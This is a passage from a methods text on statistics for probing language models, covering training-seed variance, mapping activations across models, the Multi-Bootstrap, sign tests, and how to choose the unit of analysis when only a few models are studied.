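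Changing the training seed as well increases the disagreement. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned BERTs on the same task and found that two copies of one BERT gave the same answer to 93.6% of ordinary items, while copies of two different BERTs did so on 90.1%. On items designed to defeat shortcuts, agreement fell to 88.3% for copies of one BERT and 81.9% for copies of two. These networks were complete classifiers, but the pattern probably matters for probes too. A researcher who compares training seeds should include her transfer tests, since agreement on familiar items may hide large differences on unfamiliar ones.

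### Why probe weights don't carry over

A probe trained on one network usually doesn't work on another, even if both contain the same information. Often the probe's weights don't fit because the activations differ in size. Llama-3.2-1B's activations have 2,048 numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B's have 8,192. Even if two networks have the same width, position 17 can mean something different in each, because the random starting weights influence what each position represents.

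*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes permutation symmetry, which is one reason a probe's weights may not work on another network. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. If the activation for one statement is (3, 1) and the probe's weights are (2, −1), the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. In a second network that is identical except that these two neurons are swapped, the activation is (1, 3), and the old weights give 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. Retraining the probe on the second network gives the weights (−1, 2) and a score of 5 again.

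If the second network's activations are a rotated version of the first's, rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same predictions, which is also why random rotations make a poor null for linear probes. Researchers therefore retrain the probe on each network and compare the scores. A low cosine similarity between the two probes' weights would not show whether the networks represent the property in the same way.

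A learned map can often bring the activations of real networks close together, even though the networks are not exact rotations of each other. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted a linear map for each of the 20 ordered pairs of five models. It then mapped the activation for a held-out item from one model to the other and found its nearest neighbour among 32 candidates. This was the same item in 70% to 97% of cases, depending on the pair, compared with 3% by chance. The best map linked Mamba, which is not a transformer, to SmolLM2, although Mamba had looked least like the other models before the mapping. But picking one item out of 32 is a coarse test, and each map had up to 4.2 million weights fitted to only 128 items. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) notes that maps restricted to rotations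 and reflections are usually more stable and accurate than unrestricted linear ones.

With such a map, a researcher can use a probe on a second model without retraining it. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier trained on one model largely kept its accuracy on mapped activations from another. But a linear map followed by a linear probe is also a linear probe on the second model, so training the map with the labels is close to ordinary retraining. The paper describes its alignment as task-supervised. Fitting the map without labels, on texts unrelated to the property, would give stronger evidence that the two models share a direction.

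A map can also put activations close to their targets and still lose information the task needs. Ren and colleagues replaced the last-layer activations of one fine-tuned BERT with mapped activations from another. On a task with three possible answers, accuracy was 37% with linear regression, 76% with an invertible neural network and 30% with an ordinary neural network. In their earlier tests, the ordinary network had produced smaller distances than the invertible one.

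### Training-seed variance in 25 BERTs

The MultiBERTs, the 25 copies of BERT-Base that Sellam and colleagues retrained, let researchers measure variation across training seeds. The original BERT did better than all 25 copies at recognising duplicate questions and worse at answering questions about a passage. Chance may not be the only cause of these differences, because the copies trained for twice as many steps on a newer collection of the same kinds of text.

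The main case study resembles a probe study because Sellam and colleagues kept each BERT fixed and trained a small neural network on its activations to decide whom a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the network's preference for male or female pronouns and the actual share of men and women in each occupation. They trained five of these networks for each BERT, using a different probe seed for each network.

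Accuracy hardly varied between BERTs (62.6%, plus or minus 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. When averaged over each BERT's five classifiers, the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.11 across BERTs. To find out how much of this variation came from training the classifiers, Sellam and colleagues drew random sets of five classifiers, ignoring which BERT each came from. The averages of these sets had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

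A standard deviation of 0.05 for averages of five runs implies about 0.05 × √5 = 0.11 for single runs. Averaging the five runs of one BERT therefore barely reduced the spread, so those runs must have been similar to each other. Nearly all the variance came from the training seed. A researcher who had retrained only the classifier, on a single BERT, would have concluded that the bias measure was stable.

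### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for the limited numbers of training seeds and test items together. The researcher arranges her probe's results in a table with a row for each test item and a column for each training seed. She then follows these steps:

1. Draw as many training seeds as she has, with replacement.
2. Draw as many test items as she has, with replacement, and use the same draw for every seed. If items are dependent, draw whole groups.
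3. Compute the score for each drawn seed on the drawn items, and average over the seeds. If she trained several probes per network, average over those too.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 1,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 1,000 averages is the standard error. For a comparison between two methods, the share of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign serves as a one-sided p-value. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for averages such as accuracy when there are many seeds and items, and they conjecture that it also works for AUROC.

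In a paired design, each network in one group shares its training seed with one network in the other group. For example, a researcher might probe five networks, train each a little further on new data, and probe them again. These AUROCs are invented.

| Training seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| After extra training | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
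| Difference | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Suppose the first draw selects seeds 2, 2, 4, 5 and 1. The paired method uses these seeds for both rows, so the averages are 0.792 and 0.818, a difference of 0.026. If the second row instead came from five networks trained from scratch, the two networks in each column would be unrelated, and the researcher would draw seeds for each row separately. A draw of 3, 1, 1, 5 and 2 for the second row would give an average of 0.804 and a difference of 0.012.

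Over many draws, the paired differences vary much less than the unpaired ones. Ignoring variation from the test items, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.01/√5 = 0.004 for the paired design and √((0.0058 + 0.0064)/5) = 0.049 for the unpaired one. Some networks are easier to probe than others, and pairing cancels out this variation, so the average gain of 0.03 is clear in the paired design but can't be distinguished from noise in the unpaired one.

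Sellam and colleagues used both designs to test a way of reducing gender bias. They trained each BERT further on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns, and the bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (paired p = 0.001). They also trained 25 new BERTs on such text from the start. The new BERTs had an average correlation of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the BERTs with extra training, but the unpaired p-value was 0.132. Resampling only the occupations would have given p = 0.053. Resampling only the training seeds would have given p = 0.005, so a researcher who treated the 60 occupations as fixed would have reported a clear improvement.

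When only one copy of the comparison model exists, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the model with many seeds and reporting where the single copy falls relative to it. This doesn't show how much the comparison model would have varied if its developer had trained it again.

The Multi-Bootstrap can be overconfident with few seeds. In the invented example, all five differences are positive, so every paired resample of the seeds gives a positive average. If the test set is large, the p-value will be close to zero. But if the extra training had no effect and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would be positive in 1 of 32 studies (about 3%). The p < 0.001 that Sellam and colleagues report for a comparison of five BERTs after one and two million training steps deserves the same caution.

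### Fifty Pythias

BERT reads text in both directions and fills in missing words, while most current language models predict the next token. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the seed comparison to next-token models. They trained Pythia nine more times at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With the five existing models, there are 50 runs, ten per size. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the way documents were combined into training batches.

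They probed these models for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, named entities, sentiment and topic. Each probe's input was a weighted average of all layers, with weights learned during the probe's training, so they did not have to choose a layer. One measure of success was macro-F1, which combines a probe's precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The other was the probe's description length on the trained model divided by its description length on the same model before training. A lower ratio means training made the property easier to extract.

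Both measures began to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and were close to their final values by step 10,000 for most properties. In the smallest models, some scores later fell. Larger models had higher F1 scores. The final description-length ratios for syntactic properties were similar at all sizes, but those for semantic properties such as sentiment were 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models with more than 100 million parameters.

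Van der Wal and colleagues plot the standard deviation over seeds as a band around each curve and conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. They don't tabulate the standard deviations, so a researcher who needs them to plan a study would have to compute them from the released models. They also measure the angle between probes, but only between successive checkpoints of the same run, where it falls to about 20 degrees by the end of training. Their evidence that seeds are similar is therefore that the curves agree, and the activations could still differ in ways the seven probes don't detect.

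Seeds with similar scores can also disagree on individual items. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare two seeds' answers to multiple-choice questions. It settled at about 0.5, although models of the same size usually had similar accuracy across seeds.

Two of the 50 runs were unstable. Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model had sudden jumps in training loss, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Statistics of their weights also changed in an unusual way during training. A researcher who picked one of the ten largest models at random would have a 20% chance of getting an unstable run, and one who picked three would have a 53% chance of getting at least one.

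*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) happened to include both in a check on seeds 1 to 5. The paper looks for a map that matches a network's activations to the steps of a simple algorithm. Its main trends held across the five seeds, with two exceptions. One was a seed for which it found no match, and the paper suggests that the map for that seed was poorly trained.

Unstable runs show up in the training loss, so a researcher can decide whether to exclude them before she sees any probe scores. If her claim is about the training procedure, she should report the results both with and without these runs, because the procedure occasionally produces them.

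### From small models to large ones

Training ten copies of a 70-billion-parameter model is too expensive for almost any research group. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that small models can stand in for larger ones, because the curves for models of different sizes had average correlations of 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for the description-length ratio and 0.94 for the angles.

These correlations suggest only that small models can be used to predict when and in what order larger ones learn these properties, at least up to 410 million parameters. They don't show that the variance between seeds is the same at every size. A correlation also ignores the level and scale of the scores. If F1 rises from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.4 in a small model and from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.8 in a large one, the correlation is 1, although the large model scores twice as high. Van der Wal and colleagues also joined the curves for all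 seven properties before computing the correlations, which therefore partly reflect that some properties are easier than others in every model.

Other evidence on that variance is mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token predictions differed between seeds during training. The predictions first became more similar and then diverged. Larger models converged again late in training, while the smallest never did, so seed variance measured in small models could overestimate the variance in large ones. Predictions also converged faster for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words, which suggests that a part-of-speech probe might be more stable across seeds than a probe for obscure facts. But Fehlauer and colleagues studied outputs rather than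 activations, and both unstable runs in *PolyPythias* were of the largest model size.

Direct evidence for larger models is scarce. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the model's developers have not released the checkpoints. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) recommends Pythia and OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, as practical options for now. A researcher can measure seed variance in one of these and test the main result on a few larger models, as long as she doesn't assume the larger models have the same variance.

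### Seventeen models from five families

For large models, researchers usually compare model families instead of seeds. Wu and colleagues audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, they repeated the geography probe by giving each model the names of 45 cities in the prompt "The city of …" and training a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the last token.

The probe worked in every model, with an R² of 0.43 to 0.68 on held-out cities, compared with about zero for shuffled labels. Model size made no obvious difference. The R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude in the smallest Qwen model, and 0.58 and 0.45 in the largest. With 45 cities, an R² near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so most of these differences could be noise.

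The agreement between families makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one training run. But shuffled labels are a weak baseline, and name embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 in the earlier experiment on pythia-160m. The audit shows that city coordinates are decodable in all 17 models, but not how much the layers add to the embeddings.

Number coding varied more. Every model had neurons whose responses depended strongly on the size of a number, but the form of the response differed. Wu and colleagues measured what share of the 30 best neurons had bell-shaped responses, though this share depends on the selection rule. They also tested whether neurons with bell-shaped responses responded the same way to "17" and "seventeen".

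| Family | Models | Training stage | Bell-shaped share | Correlation between digits and words | R² for coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 | Base | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Llama | 4 | Fine-tuned | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 | 0.46–0.67 |
| Phi | 2 | One of each | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Mistral | 2 | Fine-tuned | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 | 0.53–0.67 |
| Gemma | 2 | Fine-tuned | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 | 0.47–0.68 |

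Llama has many bell-shaped neurons that respond similarly to digits and words, and Qwen has few, so the result of studying only one model would have depended on which one it was. The two Gemma models differ from each other almost as much as Llama differs from Qwen, so model family doesn't explain all of the differences. Random neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models also had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51 between their responses to digits and words, so the bell-shaped neurons' advantage is sometimes modest.

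Another test in the audit shows that agreement across many models can come from the method. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that matter for Chinese or for English, switched them off, and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. They first ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each affects the model's loss. Switching off the Chinese neurons worsened predictions of Chinese text significantly more than English text in all 17 models, while the corresponding effect for English was significant in only five.

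The finding across 17 models that specialised neurons exist for Chinese but rarely for English depended on how a language neuron was defined. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each language and repeated the test on nine models, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven. They describe the asymmetry as reversed, although the equal counts suggest that it mostly disappeared. Repeating a study on more models with the same method can't correct an error that the method introduces in all of them.

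### Making layers and units comparable

Layer 12 is more than a third of the way through a model with 32 layers but less than a sixth of the way through one with 80. The usual solution is to match layers by relative depth:

matching layer in model 2 = layer in model 1 × (layers in model 2)/(layers in model 1)

A researcher can match layers across models by relative depth, so that layer 12 of 32 corresponds to layer 30 of 80. This rule is easy to apply, but two models may not perform the same computations at the same relative depth. If the claim is that a property is decodable somewhere in each model, the researcher can choose the best layer for each model separately, using data that she doesn't use for the final test. If the claim is about where the property appears, she should plot the probe scores at every layer against relative depth for all the models.

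She can also match layers by their activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the same set of texts. For each layer, the researcher subtracts the average activation and computes the dot product for every pair of texts. With K_ij for texts i and j in the first layer and L_ij in the second,

CKA = sum of K_ij × L_ij / √(sum of K_ij² × sum of L_ij²)

The value is 1 if the dot products are the same up to a constant factor. Rotating the activations doesn't change it, and the layers can have different widths. She computes it for every pair of layers and matches the layers in the pairs with the highest values. A layer in a shallow model may correspond to several in a deep one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) allows for this by learning maps between several layers at once.

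Training seeds may also matter more in deeper layers. When Ren and colleagues aligned the 25 MultiBERTs, the remaining squared distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose to more than 0.06 in the deepest layers. Fine-tuning doubled the maximum to about 0.12 and left the early layers nearly unchanged. Part of the increase with depth could come from larger activations, since the distance depends on their scale. Comparing seeds at an early layer could still understate the variation for a probe that reads a late layer.

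The steering experiment in the audit shows how much the length of the steering vector and the choice of layer can matter. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. With a fixed coefficient, the effect seemed to grow with model size across five Qwen3 models. But the added vector was 12% to 27% as long as the activation, depending on the model. The fixed layer, two-thirds of the way through, was also too shallow for all five models, and the best layer was at about 80% of the depth. When Wu and colleagues scaled the vector to the length of the activations and chose the layer using separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though a moderate increase remained possible.

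AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of a probe's scores, but the effect of penalising large weights depends on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, its probe needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores, so a penalty on squared weights is 100 times weaker. The researcher can avoid this by standardising each activation dimension or choosing the penalty separately for each model.

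Larger models also have wider activations, so a probe on a larger model has more weights to fit and can overfit more easily. Reducing every model's activations to the same number of principal components, chosen on the training data, makes the probes equally flexible. But this can discard the property being probed if it accounts for little of the variance, so researchers should also report results with the full activations.

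### What else differs between two families

Even with matched layers and probes, a Llama and a Qwen differ in their data, tokenizer, training recipe and often their size, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to any one of these. Size comparisons within a family have fewer confounds, but Wu and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 models are separate training runs whose data and recipes may also differ.

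Fine-tuning can matter as much as model family. All seven Qwen models in the audit are base models, which were not fine-tuned for conversation, while nearly all the others were. The lack of fine-tuning could therefore explain why bell-shaped neurons are rare in Qwen. Phi-4 is some evidence against this, because the audit lists it as a base model and 27% of its best number neurons were bell-shaped, but it is only one model. Numerical precision also differed between models. Those with 24 billion parameters or more ran with their weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, though the audit found similar results for Qwen3-32B at 8 and 16 bits.

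The experiments by Lu and colleagues on who does what in a sentence show how large the problem is. These are the average accuracies of their best probes on 48 items.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned for instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.924 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.826 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.569 | 0.660 |

The gap between the base Qwen and the fine-tuned Llama is 0.30, compared with 0.10 between the two base models and 0.22 between the two fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned version scored lower than the base for Qwen and Llama but higher for Gemma, although the Gemma difference is only about four items and could be noise. So a researcher can't correct for fine-tuning by subtracting a fixed amount. She needs to compare base models with base models and fine-tuned models with fine-tuned models. Where a developer publishes both versions, she can probe both to estimate the effect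 of fine-tuning within that family.

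## Drawing conclusions from a handful of models

A researcher may have good probe scores from five or eight models, each with an interval, but she still has to decide whether she can conclude anything about models she hasn't tested. Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they scan 20 people and want to draw a conclusion about people in general.

### First each subject, then the population

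Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, describe the standard procedure, which has two levels. At the first level, the researcher estimates an effect separately for each person, such as the difference in a brain region's response to two kinds of picture. The estimate varies around the person's true effect with variance σ₁², because the scans are noisy. At the second level, the true effects vary between people around the population mean μ with variance σ₂². The estimate for a randomly chosen person therefore has

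mean μ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

The second-level test is an ordinary t-test, which divides the average of the M people's estimates by s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of those estimates. Because s reflects variation both within and between people, a significant result supports a claim about the population. Earlier imaging studies had included only the within-person variance, σ₁², so their results applied only to the people they had scanned.

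In a two-level analysis of probe results, models take the place of people. At the first level, each model gets one score, calculated from many items. The second level is a t-test across those scores. The t-test assumes that the models are independent draws from a population the researcher can define.

Even when that is true, the t-test can give odd results with few models. In their audit, Wu and colleagues shifted the activations of five large models along a concept's direction. They measured how much the log-probability of the concept's words rose relative to that of a control concept's words.

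| Model | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.9 | 18.5 to 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.1 | 6.0 to 8.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 2.7 to 7.2 |
| Llama-70B | 4.5 | 3.0 to 6.1 |

The average is 9.0 and the standard deviation is 7.8, so t = 9.0/(7.8/√5) = 2.6 and p = 0.06. The second-level test is not significant, although the effect is clearly positive in every model. Gemma's large effect raises the standard deviation more than it raises the average. If Gemma's effect had been only 6, t would have been about 12. The t-test assumes a normal distribution, which fits these five numbers poorly.

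### What agreement in sign can establish

A sign test avoids that assumption by considering only the direction of each effect. If positive and negative effects are equally likely, the probability that all M models have a positive effect is

p = 1/2^M

If the effect is positive in all five of five models, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.031. With four models the p-value is 0.0625, so four models can't reach the 5% level however strong the effects are. These values are one-sided and apply only if the researcher chose the direction in advance. Otherwise she has to double them, and she needs at least six models to reach the 5% level. Exceptions also raise the p-value sharply. If seven of eight effects are positive, it is 9/256, or 0.035, and if six are positive, it is 0.14.

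A sign-flip permutation test keeps the sizes of the effects and flips their signs at random. It has the same minimum p-value, because M effects have only 2^M patterns of signs. A t-test can give a smaller p-value with four models, but only by assuming that the effects are normally distributed, which nobody can check with four numbers.

### Why an average above chance may not be typical

The t-test has another problem when researchers compare accuracies with chance. Allefeld and colleagues point out that a classifier's true accuracy can't be below chance when the training and test data pose the same problem. If the activations contain no usable information about the property, the true accuracy is 50%, and if they contain some, it is higher. An observed accuracy can fall below 50%, but only because of random variation in the data.

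The average true accuracy of a population can therefore be 50% only if every member's true accuracy is 50%. So a t-test against 50% tests the global null, the hypothesis that no member of the population has the effect. Rejecting it shows that some members have the effect, but not that the effect is typical.

*Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* (2018), a brain-imaging study that adopts this argument, warns that such t-tests will probably be significant even if only a small minority of people show the effect. How small depends on the sample. Suppose k of M models have equally strong effects, the others are exactly at chance, and the test sets are so large that item noise is negligible. Then

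t = √(k(M − 1)/(M − k))

Significance at the one-sided 5% level requires at least three positive models, and three are enough however many models are tested. If three of eight models have an accuracy of 90% and the other five are at 50%, the average is 65% and p is 0.04. Three positive models out of 50, only 6% of the sample, would also be enough.

The argument does not apply to some probe scores, and for these the t-test keeps its usual meaning. Allefeld and colleagues exempt tests in which a classifier is trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another. A probe's score on a new dataset is of this kind and can fall below chance, as it did for some deception probes that ranked examples backwards in the earlier transfer tests. The difference between a trained network's score and a random network's can also be negative.

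### Estimating how common an effect is

An alternative is to estimate prevalence, the share of the population that has the effect. The researcher runs a significance test within each model and counts the positive results. If a share γ of all models would give a positive result, M randomly chosen models will all do so with probability γ^M. The 95% lower bound on γ is the value at which this probability is 5%:

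γ = 0.05^(1/M)

For eight models this is 69%, and for three it is 37%.

Some positive results may be false. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, include them by writing the probability of a positive result as

θ = γ + (1 − γ)α

where α is the false-positive rate of the test within each model. Setting θ^M to 0.05 gives a slightly lower bound:

γ = (0.05^(1/M) − α)/(1 − α)

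| Models, all positive | One-sided sign-test p | Lower bound on prevalence, no false positives | Lower bound, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 37% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 47% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 55% | 53% |
| 8 | 0.004 | 69% | 67% |
| 17 | 0.000008 | 84% | 83% |

The result for eight models has a p-value of 0.004, but it is compatible with nearly a third of models lacking the effect. Assuming no false positives, the lower bound on the share of models with the effect falls from 69% to 53% if one of the eight tests is negative.

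These bounds assume that the models are independent random draws from the population. They also assume that every test has the same false-positive rate, so a researcher who searches for the best layer in each model must correct for that search first. Missed effects lower the bounds but don't invalidate them. If all models had the effect and each test detected it 80% of the time, all eight tests would be positive in only 17% of studies. A negative result may therefore come from a small test set rather than from a model without the effect.

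Allefeld and colleagues recommend a permutation version based on the lowest score in the sample. The researcher shuffles the labels within each model and finds how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the lowest of the M real scores. That frequency replaces α. If it is one in 1,000 for eight models, the bound is 69%. Stronger effects can't raise the bound further, so a higher bound requires more models.

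Prevalence can also reveal effects that cancel out in an average. Ince and colleagues simulated 50 people whose true effects varied around a mean of zero, with 500 trials each. A t-test across people found no significant average effect, but 32 of the 50 had significant individual effects, for an estimated prevalence of 62%. Instruction tuning may affect probes in a similar way, since it was associated with lower scores in a Qwen and a Llama model but a higher score in a Gemma model.

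However, Ince and colleagues overstate how much a few positive results prove. They give a p-value of 0.0012 under the global null when two of five people pass a test at the 5% level, and say that this is stronger evidence than a t-test over 50 people with p = 0.008. But 0.0012 is the probability that three or more people pass. The probability that two or more pass is 0.023, so two passes are weaker evidence than the t-test, though three would be stronger.

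Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) wrote in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* that researchers can apply the method directly to deep neural networks. The same arithmetic works for networks, but the assumption of random sampling is much harder to justify for them than for people.

### The case for studying a few subjects closely

Some psychologists argue that small samples are often better than large ones. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point to Ebbinghaus, who discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself. They also point to vision research, where many papers report on two or three people, often members of the laboratory. Each person completes enough trials to give a clear answer on their own, so a study of three people is three replications. Smith and Little admit that the classic studies are a biased selection, because people have forgotten the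 single-subject studies that were wrong. They claim only that reliable findings don't always need many subjects.

They also warn that an average can have a shape that no individual has. If each person learns a task in one sudden jump but at a different time, the average learning curve rises smoothly. Averaging probe scores across models can have the same effect. Suppose accuracy jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 in each of four models, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the depth respectively. The average then climbs in four equal steps, and a reader might conclude that each model builds up the property gradually. Plotting each model separately prevents this mistake.

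By contrast, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (2019) argues that small studies miss most true effects and usually exaggerate the ones they find, because only an exaggerated estimate reaches significance. Suppose that extra training raises the AUROC by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between models. With four models, the standard error is 0.025, so the observed average gain must be about 0.08 to be significant in a two-sided t-test. That is more than two and a half times the true gain.

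The claim determines which argument applies. Thousands of test items can establish an effect within each of four models, as Smith and Little recommend, but they can't make an average over four models precise. Smith and Little accept that questions about how an effect varies across a population need larger samples. They object to averages over undefined populations, and "language models" is one unless the researcher specifies sizes, dates and types of training.

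### Fifty subjects from one network

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, argue that testing a single model is no better than testing a single human subject, because nobody can tell whether it is typical. They also reject samples of different models, since a behaviour may appear only in some of them, for example above a certain size. Instead, they use dropout to create a population from each model. Each copy has its own fixed selection of units switched off, so the same copy can be tested throughout an experiment, as a human participant would be. They recommend 50 copies with 10% of the units switched off. When they switched off more than half, the effects they were studying disappeared.

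People consider a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin. In one experiment, Roberts and colleagues tested whether models give the word "bird" a higher probability after more typical examples. These probabilities correlated less strongly with human typicality ratings over the copies than in the original models. They conclude that experiments on single models overestimate such effects.

But switching off a tenth of a network's units damages it, and damage alone could weaken the correlation. The copies also share one training run. If the standard deviation is 0.04 between training runs and 0.02 between copies, the average of 50 copies has a standard error of

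√(0.04² + 0.02²/50) = 0.040

as an estimate for the training procedure. A researcher who treated the copies as independent models would calculate 0.02/√50 = 0.003. Roberts and colleagues present the narrower confidence band around their population's regression line as an advantage. For claims about other models, that narrowness is pseudoreplication, because it comes from counting dependent observations as independent.

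The copies are still useful for testing a different claim, that an effect in this network survives the loss of some of its units. For that claim, each copy is a separate subject. Similarly, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model count separately only when the claim concerns what varied between them.

### Where networks differ from brains

Probing and brain decoding use the same kinds of classifiers, and both are prone to circular analysis and dependent data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes another problem from neuroscience, where different research groups reached different results from the same brain data and the same question. A researcher who runs one analysis on eight models can see how the results vary across those models, but not how they would vary under a different analysis.

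One major difference between brain imaging and probe studies is noise. A person's brain responds differently each time she sees the same picture, so an imaging researcher gains precision by showing it repeatedly. A network computes the same activations from the same text every time, apart from rounding, so "many measurements per subject" in a probe study has to mean many statements and prompts. Adding more of them can make σ₁² tiny, but the number of models then limits precision.

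Unlike researchers who study people, those who study models can also create their own subjects and controls. They can train the same architecture on the same data with ten seeds to get ten draws from a precisely defined population. For a control, they can scramble a network's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests re-initialising one block at a time, or using partly trained checkpoints, to rule out more specific explanations.

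### Shared ancestry and shared test items

Models downloaded from the internet are a much worse sample because developers reuse each other's architectures and train on overlapping text. Of the nine models that Roberts and colleagues studied, at least six were trained on the same collection of books, and two were small models trained to imitate larger ones.

Dependence between models reduces the effective sample size, just as dependence between items does. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, seven of the 17 models were Qwen models. If scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5 and different families are unrelated, the average over the 17 models is about as precise as an average over six independent ones. If the scores of every pair of models have a correlation of at least 0.1, perhaps because all the models were trained on the same websites, the average is never more precise than one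 over ten independent models, however many are tested. These correlations are assumptions, and a researcher with two models per family can estimate them only very roughly.

Models in one study usually share test items too, which can make a sign test's p-value far too small. Suppose there is no effect, but the choice of items happens to raise or lower all the scores together. For example, let each of eight models have a score equal to its own random draw minus one common draw from the same distribution, so that any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. All eight scores are positive only when the common draw is the smallest of the nine, which has a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11. The sign test instead gives p = 0.004. The Multi-Bootstrap avoids this problem because it redraws the items for all models together.

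### An average over eight models

In their study of emotional self-ratings, Martorell and Bianchi estimate a separate coefficient for each of eight models and average the results. Their equation and bootstrap don't treat the models as a random sample, so their intervals apply to new conversations with these eight models but not to other models.

For interest, the association after the question averaged 0.27 across the eight models, but it was 0.88 in Llama 3.1 8B. The other seven must have averaged about 0.18, so Llama 3.1 8B contributed roughly 40% of the total. If the eight models were a random sample, the 95% interval for the population average would extend at least 0.2 on either side of 0.27, even if the other seven had identical coefficients.

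The eight models are also not independent. Four are Gemmas, three are Llamas and one is a Qwen. For wellbeing, the association before the question was positive in all eight. A sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004 if each model counts as a separate subject, but 0.125 if each family does. The finding that larger models did no better is also less secure than it may seem, because Martorell and Bianchi estimated the trend with model size within families, so the only Qwen contributed nothing to it.

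These limits matter less for their main warning, that researchers shouldn't rely on such ratings to measure a model's internal state. A few clear failures are enough to refute the assumption that a method works in every model, but showing that it fails in most models would require a proper sample.

### Layers as subjects

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used language models' activations to predict brain recordings of people listening to speech. They needed only a few directions in the activations. In one dataset, directions chosen to predict the recordings reached nearly their best performance with an average of 20 dimensions, while principal components generally needed hundreds.

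To test such differences, they used model–layer pairs as units. They took five layers from each of five trained models and a randomly initialised GPT-2, and added a set of fixed word vectors. Their sign-flip test changed the sign of each pair's difference independently, but layers of the same model are not independent. If the differences at a model's five layers have a correlation of 0.5, a test on 30 such pairs has a false-positive rate of roughly 17% instead of 5%. At a correlation of 0.9, the rate is about 22%.

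The simplest correction is to flip all the layers of a model together. Five trained models give only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL belong to the same family, so using families as units leaves only four. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.0625, and no result could be significant at the 0.05 level.

This doesn't cast doubt on the main finding for the models tested, because the difference between tens and hundreds of dimensions is large and appeared in all three datasets. The choice of unit matters more for closer comparisons, such as whether directions learned from other people's brains work as well as those that include the listener's own. For that comparison, Paris and Finn averaged over participants before running the test, so the test doesn't measure how much people vary. A claim about listeners in general would need participants as units.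 The datasets had nine, eight and three participants, and a sign test on three people can't give a p-value below 0.125.

Their correlation of 0.58 between two kinds of transfer loss has a similar problem. Its 184 points come from only six pairings of a source dataset with a target dataset. If both losses depend mainly on which datasets are paired, the effective sample size is much closer to six than to 184. A correlation of 0.58 is significant with 12 independent points but not with six. Calculating the correlation within each pairing would help show whether the result depends on the choice of datasets.

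### Matching the unit to the claim

A researcher can decide on the unit before she collects any data by writing down the sentence she hopes to publish.

| Claim | What she has to repeat | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| "In this model" | Items and prompts | An interval within the model, and no test across models |
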